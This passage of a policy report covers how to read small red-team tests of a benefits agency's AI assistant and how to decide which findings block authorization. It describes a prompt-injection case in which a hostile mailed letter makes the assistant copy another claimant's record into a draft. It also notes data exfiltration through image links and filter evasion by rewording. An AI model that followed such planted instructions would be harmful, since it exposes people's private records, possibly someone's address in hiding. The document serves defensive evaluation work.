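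The report deals with accuracy tests, but the distinction applies directly to attacks too. If the agency ran each of its 60 letters 20 times, it would know very precisely how the assistant handles those 60. It would still be uncertain about other letters from the same six families, and the statistics would not cover a seventh family at all.

Repeated runs also help a team tell a hostile letter that always works from one that works occasionally, which a single run can't do. NIST describes two groups of questions on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On the questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On the logic questions, they varied more from run to run on the same question.

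There is less official advice on interpreting a small red-team exercise. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations but excludes red teaming.

### Scoring errors matter more when successes are rare

All these calculations assume that the scorer recognizes every success. With an imperfect judge, the reported rate is a mixture:

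reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can distort comparisons. The formula also shows why rare events are hard to measure. If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, then when attacks succeed half the time, the measured success rate is 47.5%, which is close. When they succeed 1% of the time, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged successes are false alarms.

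The choice of scoring method can more than double a measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when a check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand.

With only 60 drafts, false alarms are easy to discard. Missed disclosures are a bigger problem because nobody rechecks a draft that looks clean. If the scorer catches only 80% of disclosures, a clean run of 60 is consistent with a disclosure rate of up to 6.1%, instead of 4.9% with a perfect scorer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. To answer that question, the benefits team can plant many disclosures in the drafts, not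 just one, before the trials and report the share that the scorer finds.

### What the numbers do support

No small test can measure the assistant's overall risk. Here, the bound for the same 60 trials ranges from 4.9% to 39% depending on the correlation, and it covers only six attacks. The percentages are still useful for several narrower questions.

A small test can rule out a high success rate for the attacks it includes. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are too few to show that the treatment is safe, but enough to justify a larger trial.

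Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This claim is about how often attacks succeed, not whether they can, so it is consistent with the asymmetry between the two. If the trials are independent, 60 clean ones are about 26 times as likely when the true rate is 5% as when it is 10%. Even with one successful attack among the 60, the result is still about 12 times as likely at 5%. The disclosed record therefore proves that the assistant can leak data, but also suggests that these attacks make it leak less than one time in ten. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rare failures, since it is only 3% more likely at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%.

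The trials can also **compare two versions** of the assistant if both face the same letters under the same settings. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, specifies the exact McNemar test for this. The team ignores every letter that had the same result on both versions and looks at the ones that changed. If the versions are equally vulnerable, each change is equally likely to go either way. Three letters that worked on the old version and fail on the new one, with none going the other way, would happen by chance one time in eight. Five would happen one time in 32, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. If all five belong to one family, though, they may amount to a single change.

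A small test cannot reliably detect small differences between two versions of a system. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. The scoring also has to make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

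**Checking a repair** is easier because it involves one known attack. Suppose a letter succeeded in 14 of 20 runs before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. At the old rate of 70%, the attack would almost never fail 20 times in a row, so the repair has clearly changed something. But if the letter originally worked only 5% of the time, it would have a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row even without a repair. The team would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. The testers should therefore measure how often an attack works before the developers fix it, so they know how many reruns to do.

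Finally, numbers can **show how hard the testers tried**. "No attack succeeded" could describe an afternoon or a year of work. TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* recommends limiting any such statement to the attacks attempted, the effort applied and the version tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates the average dollar cost per attempt as well as the success rate. For attacks written by hand, the hours spent are probably more informative.

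Kaur's reporting template includes the number of trials, what counts as one trial, the number of successes, the runs per prompt and the assumed correlation. For unapproved emails, the evaluation pack could record that four testers spent eight working days looking for attacks, then ran six attacks once in each of ten cases against a named version, and that the system sent no email without approval. It would give the bound as 4.9% if the trials are independent and about 16% to 24% if the correlation is 0.5. An official who later receives a clean result from another team can then check whether that team put in more or less effort.

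## Which findings should block authorization

An authorization blocker is a finding that an agency must fix or contain before a system may run. No US rule specifies which prompt injection or jailbreak findings qualify. M-25-21 sets no maximum attack success rate, and NIST leaves each organization to decide how much residual risk it will tolerate.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* requires cloud service providers to find, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities continuously from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. But each provider judges for itself whether an attacker is likely to exploit a flaw. *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) explains that FedRAMP will not recommend a specific framework for judging this because likelihood depends on so many factors.

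According to Lunato and Hughes, who write for a cloud security vendor, providers also rate each flaw's possible impact from N1 (a minimal effect on customers) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency). In a preview of the rules, FedRAMP suggested that agencies generally review overdue and accepted flaws only if they rate above N2. This makes sense for a large cloud service with hundreds of minor flaws, but the scale measures harm to agencies. If the benefits assistant gave a violent man his former partner's new address, the leak might rate N1 because the agency would keep working normally.

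*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that governments have not agreed on risk tolerances for AI systems, and argues that the public should have a say in them. A benefits agency can't settle that debate before launch, but it can at least write down its own criteria before it sees any results. The criteria proposed here are a matter of judgement, and no government has adopted them.

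### From a finding to a decision

The benefits assistant disclosed another claimant's record in a draft in one of 60 trials. Suppose the hostile letter was a scan. The testers first try to reproduce the result by running the same letter another 50 times against the same version, and 4 of the drafts contain the other claimant's record.

Next they trace every step that leads to harm. A claimant mails a letter containing a hidden instruction, the agency scans it, and the model reads the instruction. The model calls the lookup tool with someone else's claim number and copies the record into a draft. A caseworker approves the draft, and the mail software sends it to the attacker. The trials confirmed every step up to the draft, but nobody has tested whether caseworkers would notice.

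The testers then rate the finding on four points:

- **Consequence** is the worst realistic result for a person. Here it is severe, because a record may contain the address of someone in hiding.
- **Reach** is the number of people an attacker could harm. The lookup accepts any claim number, so it covers every claimant, though probably one letter at a time.
- **Attacker effort** includes the access, skill and information the attack needs. This attacker needs a stamp, a working letter and the victim's claim number. A former partner may have the number on old post.
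- **Chance of detection** is the chance that somebody notices in time to prevent the harm. It is unknown until someone tests the caseworkers.

The ratings should not be averaged into one score, because a severe consequence could then look moderate just because the attack is easy to detect. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) similarly rated a system's risk by the most severe threat to any of its components. Developers can use the effort and detection ratings to decide which of two severe findings to fix first.

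This finding is at the second of four levels on the red-team exercise's severity scale, because the record reached a draft but did not leave the agency. But nobody clicked the approval button during the test, so the official also has to consider how far the attack would get in normal use, when a busy employee might approve the draft.

Finally, the testers identify the control that should have stopped the attack, which gives the finding an owner. For example, a limit on which records the assistant may fetch belongs to NIST's access control family, so the team that runs the records service has to fix it, and the agency doesn't need to wait for a better model. Some findings won't fit an existing control. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to CAISI from a Washington think tank, lists gaps for agents in four families of NIST's controls,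 including access control. The agency should still record findings that fit no control as gaps and name an owner for each.

The official can then block the system, authorize it with conditions, or accept the finding as it is. People disagree about how to choose among these.

### Block on any demonstrated path to serious harm

One approach is to refuse authorization whenever testers show that an attacker could cause serious harm. If testers can get the system to disclose even one record, the attack is possible, and anyone who discovers it can repeat it or teach it to others. A low success rate in testing offers little reassurance, because it depends on which letters the testers wrote. Claimants also can't switch to another benefits agency, so the official would be accepting a known danger on their behalf.

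Categorical rules exist for other kinds of software. The Department of the Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025) deals with denying authorization to financial systems that fail cyber audit inspections.

Patient testers can probably find some way to hijack any model that reads outside text. Participants in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked all 13 models. If any successful hijack blocked authorization, agencies would soon learn to test less, because an agency that tested for two weeks would have to cancel its system, while one that tested for an afternoon could launch.

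Supporters of the rule have a good answer, which is to require a minimum amount of testing and count only attacks that reach a harmful result. If a hijacked model requests a stranger's record and the records service rejects the request, nothing has been disclosed. These changes make the rule workable, but the decision then depends mostly on how the agency designed the system.

### Set acceptable failure rates before testing

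*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes that defence and intelligence agencies set acceptable failure rates before testing and then compare the results with them. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Their proposal concerns models that hide goals their developers did not intend, and the controls that would contain such a model. The paper doesn't discuss prompt injection, but the same method could apply to it.

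The sample wording for a test plan states how many hours people will spend attacking the model, their experience, resources and access, and the most failures they may find in a given number of tests, with the numbers left blank. A version for the benefits assistant might say that after eight days of exploration, four testers with the design documents should cause no disclosures and at most three misleading summaries in 200 trials.

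Setting the limits before testing keeps people from moving them after seeing the results. Otherwise, when a project is late and one trial in 60 has failed, officials can easily decide that they expected that failure rate. An agency can also put the limits into a contract. Pistillo and Stix suggest that the defence and homeland security departments write them into prototype agreements and withhold the production contract if the prototype fails.

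They also want the limits to depend on what led to a failure. They would tolerate more from a model that testers had pushed hard towards bad behaviour than from one that behaved badly unprompted. Similarly, the benefits agency might tolerate an occasional misleading summary after an elaborate attack, but not one after an ordinary letter about a change of address.

Maximum acceptable rates are hard to choose. Pistillo and Stix accept that researchers can't yet identify a precise threshold for the behaviour they study, so they use the rates to recognize what "clearly falls outside of tolerable levels". For injection, the measured rate also depends on the attacks, and a team under pressure could meet any limit by choosing weaker ones. Pistillo and Stix allow for an acceptable rate of 0%, but no number of clean trials can confirm that rate, so in practice it means blocking authorization if any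 attack succeeds. Fixed rates therefore seem most useful for harms that an agency can tolerate occasionally.

### Assume attacks will succeed and limit the harm

FDD would start from the outcomes that an agency can never permit. It argues that most AI agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone gave the agent permission to do something it should never have been able to do. The official would then ask what the worst possible failure is and whether engineers have made it impossible.

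FDD borrows a method from Idaho National Laboratory called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. The team identifies the worst outcomes, maps every path that leads to them, and changes the system to remove those paths. For the benefits assistant, the worst outcomes would include sending one claimant's record to another.

This approach doesn't rely on testers guessing what attackers will write, and it fits David C's view that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. An engineer can read the code that refuses a lookup and check that it works. The code also keeps working when the provider replaces the model.

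But an agency can only remove outcomes it has thought of, so FDD recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest. Access rules cannot stop a letter from misleading the assistant about the claim it is reading. Limits can also fail, as Microsoft's did when stolen data left Copilot through a trusted Teams address. Pistillo and Stix would want evidence that the testers were at least as good at bypassing the limits as the real adversary.

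### Count the cost of blocking

Each month of delay in approving a useful system makes claimants wait longer for answers. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues that AI agents could process complex paperwork faster and more accurately, but that fear of security flaws and a risk-averse culture keep agencies from using them. Mahmood quotes CAISI's remark that these concerns "hinder adoption today".

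The argument that delay also does harm deserves more weight than security staff tend to give it. A leaked record leads to an investigation and perhaps press coverage, but no incident log records the family evicted because its housing payment came three weeks late. The authorizing official answers for a leak but rarely for a delay, and so has a personal reason to refuse. The existing process also exposes private information, because tired caseworkers sometimes put letters in the wrong envelopes. NIST tells officials to balance security and privacy against the needs of the mission.

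CAISI's remark shows that security concerns slow adoption, but those concerns may still be justified, and Mahmood thinks they are. The same paper reports that researchers have managed to hijack every frontier model and that current defences are not robust. It recommends stronger security standards as the way to speed up adoption, and does not suggest that officials should ignore a demonstrated leak. The people who gain may also be different from those who lose, since faster replies help most claimants a little, while a disclosed address could get one of them killed.

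Much of this disagreement goes away if an agency can launch without the dangerous function. The benefits assistant could summarize letters and find the right guidance without looking up any records. Claimants would get some of the help this month and the rest after the repair.

### A proposed rule

A finding should block authorization if three things are true:

1. The logs or a repeat test confirm it.
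2. It is part of a path by which someone outside the agency, or a person misusing their access, could cause serious harm with the system as it will launch.
3. No safeguard outside the model, tested by people trying to defeat it, breaks that path.

If an attack could cause serious harm and only the model's own judgement prevents it, one success should block authorization, whatever the success rate. For lesser harms, the agency should apply success-rate thresholds that it set before testing. A severe outcome that nobody has tested should also block authorization, since otherwise an agency could avoid blocking findings by skipping tests.

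If a tested safeguard blocks the attack path, the official can authorize the system on condition that the safeguard stays in place. If the harm is minor, or falls only on the person who caused it, the official can accept the finding.

This rule will sometimes block a system that would never have leaked anything. It also leaves "serious" for each agency to define. For the benefits assistant, a reasonable definition would cover disclosure of another person's record, a wrongly stopped payment, and anything that puts someone in physical danger.

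### Fewer permissions

The most direct way to fix the record disclosure is to limit which records the assistant can fetch. When a caseworker opens a claim, the records service can reject the assistant's requests for any other claim. The model may still follow the instructions in the hostile letter, but it will have no records from other claims to disclose.

Security specialists call this least privilege. Mahmood describes it as assuming that any information an agent can see might leak, and granting it only what the task needs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists it first among ten principles for managing agents.

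It would be safer to make the caseworker open a partner's linked claim by hand than to let the assistant fetch it as well, which the developers might want. Couples separate, and the records may not be up to date, so a former partner who posts a hostile letter may be the one person whose claim is still linked to the victim's.

To retest this repair, the testers should first query the records service directly, without the model. Using the assistant's credentials, they should request other people's claims and closed claims, submit malformed claim numbers, and check that the service rejects them all. They should also switch quickly between two open claims, in case the service stores the wrong one as the current claim. Then they should rerun the hostile letters through the whole system.

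### Separating hostile text from data and exits

An agency can also block this attack path by ensuring that the system never combines all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

For example, one model with no tools could read the letter and fill in a form, choosing from a list of reasons for writing and entering any dates and amounts. A second model, given the form but not the letter, could look up the record and draft a reply. Ordinary code would reject anything in the form that wasn't a listed reason, a date or a number. This would keep instructions hidden in the letter from reaching the second model, but a false date could still get through.

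Testers should put hostile text into every field and check that the code rejects it. A box for "other comments" would defeat the design, but someone will eventually ask for one because forms can't cover every claimant's circumstances. The agency would then have to choose between a safer assistant and one that can take into account why a claimant missed an appointment. The caseworker could read that part of the claimant's letter instead.

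To block routes for leaking data, the agency can also stop the preview window from loading outside images and allow the assistant to connect only to the services it needs. Mahmood recommends sandboxing, or isolating an agent from data and from systems that could run code. Testers can retest the preview window by again planting an image link in a draft by hand.

### Human approval

The benefits assistant's approval step works only if caseworkers still check each draft carefully when they have forty to clear before lunch. Mahmood warns that constant review leads people to defer to the software, and that reviewers are expensive and slow the work down. Mahmood concludes that human approval is useful alongside technical limits but unreliable alone.

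The agency can measure how often caseworkers catch a draft that contains a stranger's details. On ordinary working days, it can plant drafts with an invented person's details and count how many the caseworkers stop. Caseworkers should know that these tests happen, but not when, and the mail software should hold any planted draft they approve. The agency would learn very little from testing caseworkers in a quiet room after warning them about hackers.

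If they catch nine out of ten and the hostile scan succeeds 8% of the time, as in the repeat test, about 0.8% of such letters would get a record out of the agency. Assuming each attempt is independent, a claimant who sent 25 of them would have roughly an 18% chance of getting a record out at least once, which is far too high a risk for someone in hiding.

Approval works better when the software makes the danger visible. For example, the approval window could list every record the assistant opened while writing the draft, so that an unfamiliar name stands out. The agency should repeat the measurement after a few months, because people become less careful after seeing many harmless drafts.

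### Removing a tool

If the agency can't restrict the lookup in time, it can remove the lookup. The caseworker would then read the record on another screen and add the details to the reply. The assistant would save less time, but the official could authorize it weeks earlier.

Removing a tool means revoking the assistant's access to it. Telling the model not to use the lookup isn't enough, because a hostile letter may override that instruction. The testers should try to call the lookup with the assistant's credentials and confirm that the records service refuses. They should also look for other routes to the same data, such as a guidance search that covers a shared folder where somebody once saved a spreadsheet of claims.

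Logging every lookup would also help the agency find and warn victims, and a small, cheap model can flag suspicious actions for a person to review. But the agency can't take back an address after emailing it, so monitoring alone shouldn't change a finding from a blocker to a condition of authorization unless it stops the email before it is sent.

### Why a filter for the reported wording is no repair

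A filter that blocks the wording of a successful hostile letter may still miss the same attack with a few words changed or in Somali. Adding that wording is the quickest response, though, and the finding is marked as closed once the developers rerun the letter and the filter catches it. Adapted attacks have beaten stronger filters too. Mahmood cites an experiment in which red teams still extracted sensitive information with all the existing defences switched on.

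A filter may still be worth installing because it stops people who copy known attacks. But a letter containing a different attack could get through, so the finding should still block authorization.

NIST requires assessors to reassess a control after a repair, but its framework doesn't explain how to do so for a language model. A sensible retest would have four parts:

1. Rerun the original letter. At a success rate of 8%, it would take 36 failures in a row to bring the chance of luck below 5%. Since 4 successes in 50 could also come from a true rate near 3%, about 100 runs would be safer.
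2. Give a tester the details of the repair and a few days to get round it.
3. Rerun all 60 trials.
4. Run genuine letters, including awkward ones, to see whether the assistant still does its job.

If the repair is a limit in ordinary code, the direct tests of the records service matter most, and the first part is mainly a check. If the repair changes the model, its instructions or a filter, the best evidence comes from the tester who knows about the repair.

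### Four findings on the benefits assistant

| Finding | Consequence | Reach | Attacker effort | Chance of detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals its instructions | Minor, if they contain no secrets | The agency | Low | Low | Accept |
| Rude text appears only to the user who provoked it | Minor | One user | Low | High | Accept |
| Another claimant's record appears in a draft, once in 60 trials | Severe | Any claimant | Low, with a claim number | Unknown | Block, then authorize with conditions |
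| No unapproved emails in 60 trials | Severe if one occurred | Any claimant | Unknown | High, but only after sending | Authorize with conditions |

Revealing the system's instructions does little harm by itself. Before accepting the finding, someone should read the instructions and look for passwords, internal addresses or names. A password would block authorization until the agency had removed it from the instructions and changed it. The finding would also block authorization if an instruction were the only protection for something important, such as a rule never to open the records of people in hiding. The main problem would then be the agency's reliance on an instruction to protect those people.

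**The rude text** is an obscene limerick that a caseworker got the assistant to write after ten minutes of trying. It harms nobody except perhaps that caseworker, so the official can accept it. The decision would change if a claimant's letter could cause the assistant to put the same text into a reply to somebody else, or if the agency gave claimants a chat window. A screenshot of an official chatbot insulting a member of the public would embarrass the agency and might discourage people from claiming money they need.

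The disclosed record meets all three parts of the proposed rule. The disclosure is confirmed in the logs, the path leads to serious harm, and the only safeguard after the draft is a caseworker whose attention nobody has measured. Despite the low rate, the official should refuse to authorize the assistant with its present lookup. The official can authorize it once the records service refuses every claim except the open one and the testers have tried and failed to bypass that limit.

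**The absence of unapproved emails** in sixty trials is encouraging, but it can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%, which would be unacceptable here. The official should rely mainly on an inspection of the approval code and on direct attempts to send mail without a click. If neither finds a problem, the system can go ahead, provided the approval step stays outside the model's control. The official should also require a test of the preview window, since image links can bypass the approval step.

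### The risk statement for the disclosed record

The official needs a statement that someone could understand without having seen the tests. "Disclosure rate 1.7%, severity 2" wouldn't do. A better one might read:

> A claimant can send a letter that makes the benefits assistant put another claimant's record into a draft reply. This happened in 1 of 60 planned trials, and in 4 of 50 repeats of the letter that worked. The attacker needs the other person's claim number, which a former partner may have. If a caseworker approves the draft, the attacker receives the record, which may include the address of someone in hiding, and the agency cannot get it back. The agency has not measured how often caseworkers would notice the wrong record. The assistant must not run with its present lookup. It may run at one office once the records service refuses every claim except the open one and testers have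 failed to defeat that limit. Even then, a fault in the records service could bring the risk back, and a hostile letter could still make the assistant misstate facts about the open claim. The authorizing official accepts these remaining risks until 31 August 2027, or until a change to the model, instructions, tools or data makes the tests out of date.

The statement identifies the victim and the harm before any permission. It also separates what the testers saw from what they didn't measure, the distinction a hurried reader is most likely to miss.

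### Repairs with dates

NIST expects the plan of action and milestones to list the resources, milestones and completion dates for each repair, along with a recommendation on whether to finish it before or after authorization. If a finding blocks authorization, its repair has to be finished before authorization.

For the benefits assistant, the records team might restrict the lookup by 29 January 2027, and the testers might finish their retest by 12 February. One office could then start using it on 1 March, under an authorization that expires on 31 August. Measuring how many bad drafts caseworkers catch could wait until after the launch, with a deadline of 31 March, because the restricted lookup would already be protecting other people's records.

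The plan should also say what happens if the agency misses a date. For instance, if the March measurement is late, the office might have to stop using the drafting function until the measurement is done. Without a consequence, a temporary condition can easily last for years.

The revealed instructions and the rude text need no entry in the plan once the official accepts them. NIST still keeps accepted deficiencies in the assessment report and expects the agency to watch for changes in the threat, vulnerability, likelihood or impact. A proposal to add a chat window would be such a change, but the agency would connect it to these findings only if someone read the old report.

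Starting small is itself a good condition for authorization. Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies begin operational tests with limited permissions and low stakes, expand gradually, and investigate any worrying behaviour in the laboratory. The benefits agency could wait for three months without a disclosure at the first office before extending the assistant to a second. That wouldn't prove much about skilled attackers, but the agency would learn whether staff use the assistant as its designers expected.

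### Who can accept the risk, and what a waiver covers

The supplier can't accept the security risk for the authorizing official by promising a repair, and neither can the testers or the manager whose project is late. NIST tells the official to consult the agency's senior risk official before deciding. The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction required the official to be a government employee with expertise in the system's technology, which is a sensible requirement for anyone judging an injection finding.

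Unlike NIST's framework, that instruction also listed "ATO with conditions" as a separate decision. In September 2025, the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced a replacement framework called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025). MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as more automated, with continuous monitoring.

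High-impact AI still needs the authorizing official's signature in addition to the one M-25-21 requires, and a finding that blocks authorization still blocks it when the memo's testing requirement is waived. The memo also directs agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they can't reduce its risks properly.

An agency may still want to allow exceptions to its blocker rule. The UK's benefits department, DWP, allows exceptions to its otherwise mandatory policy on ordinary software vulnerabilities. A similar arrangement for injection findings should require the authorizing official to sign the full risk statement, give a reason for not waiting, and set an early expiry date. An official might reasonably grant an exception during a flood, when thousands of people need emergency payments and the assistant can halve the queue, but meeting a launch date would be a poor reason to grant one.

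### Changes that make the evidence expire

The tests cover only one version of the assistant. M-25-21 calls an update a "significant modification" if it changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and a change in how or where the agency uses the system can count too. FDD recommends repeating tests after significant model updates and configuration changes. Neither source specifies exactly which changes are significant, so the table proposes which ones should count for the benefits assistant.

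| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the dated version | All 60 trials and several days of new exploration |
| System prompt | Developers ask for longer summaries | All 60 trials |
| Tool | The assistant can now update addresses | The analysis of possible harm, direct tests of the tool's limits, then the trials |
| Data | The agency connects housing records or accepts letters by email | Tests of the new source and everything it could expose |
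| Use | Claimants get a chat window | A new exercise and a new authorization decision |

The agency can reasonably run the 60 trials automatically after every change, even a spelling correction in the system prompt, and involve people only if a result differs. Small changes of wording can affect a model in ways that are hard to predict, and the trials take little time once they are automated.

Changes made by outside providers are the hardest to manage, and NIST warns that they can be difficult to detect. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, providers could make most significant changes without advance government approval, and authorizing officials were expected to account for that risk. Under the 2026 rules, providers classify changes themselves. A change of certification class requires a new assessment, and other changes follow the notification rules for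 their type, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification*. The agency should therefore log the model's version identifier with every request. If the identifier changes unexpectedly, the agency should switch the assistant off or fall back to the tested version.

The evidence can also go out of date when the system hasn't changed, because someone publishes a better attack. The authorization's expiry date guarantees that the agency will eventually review the system again, but the official can also require a retest whenever researchers report a new method that works on the same model. The measured success rates go out of date first. The tests of the records service stay valid longer, since a new attack on the model doesn't change which claims the service will release.
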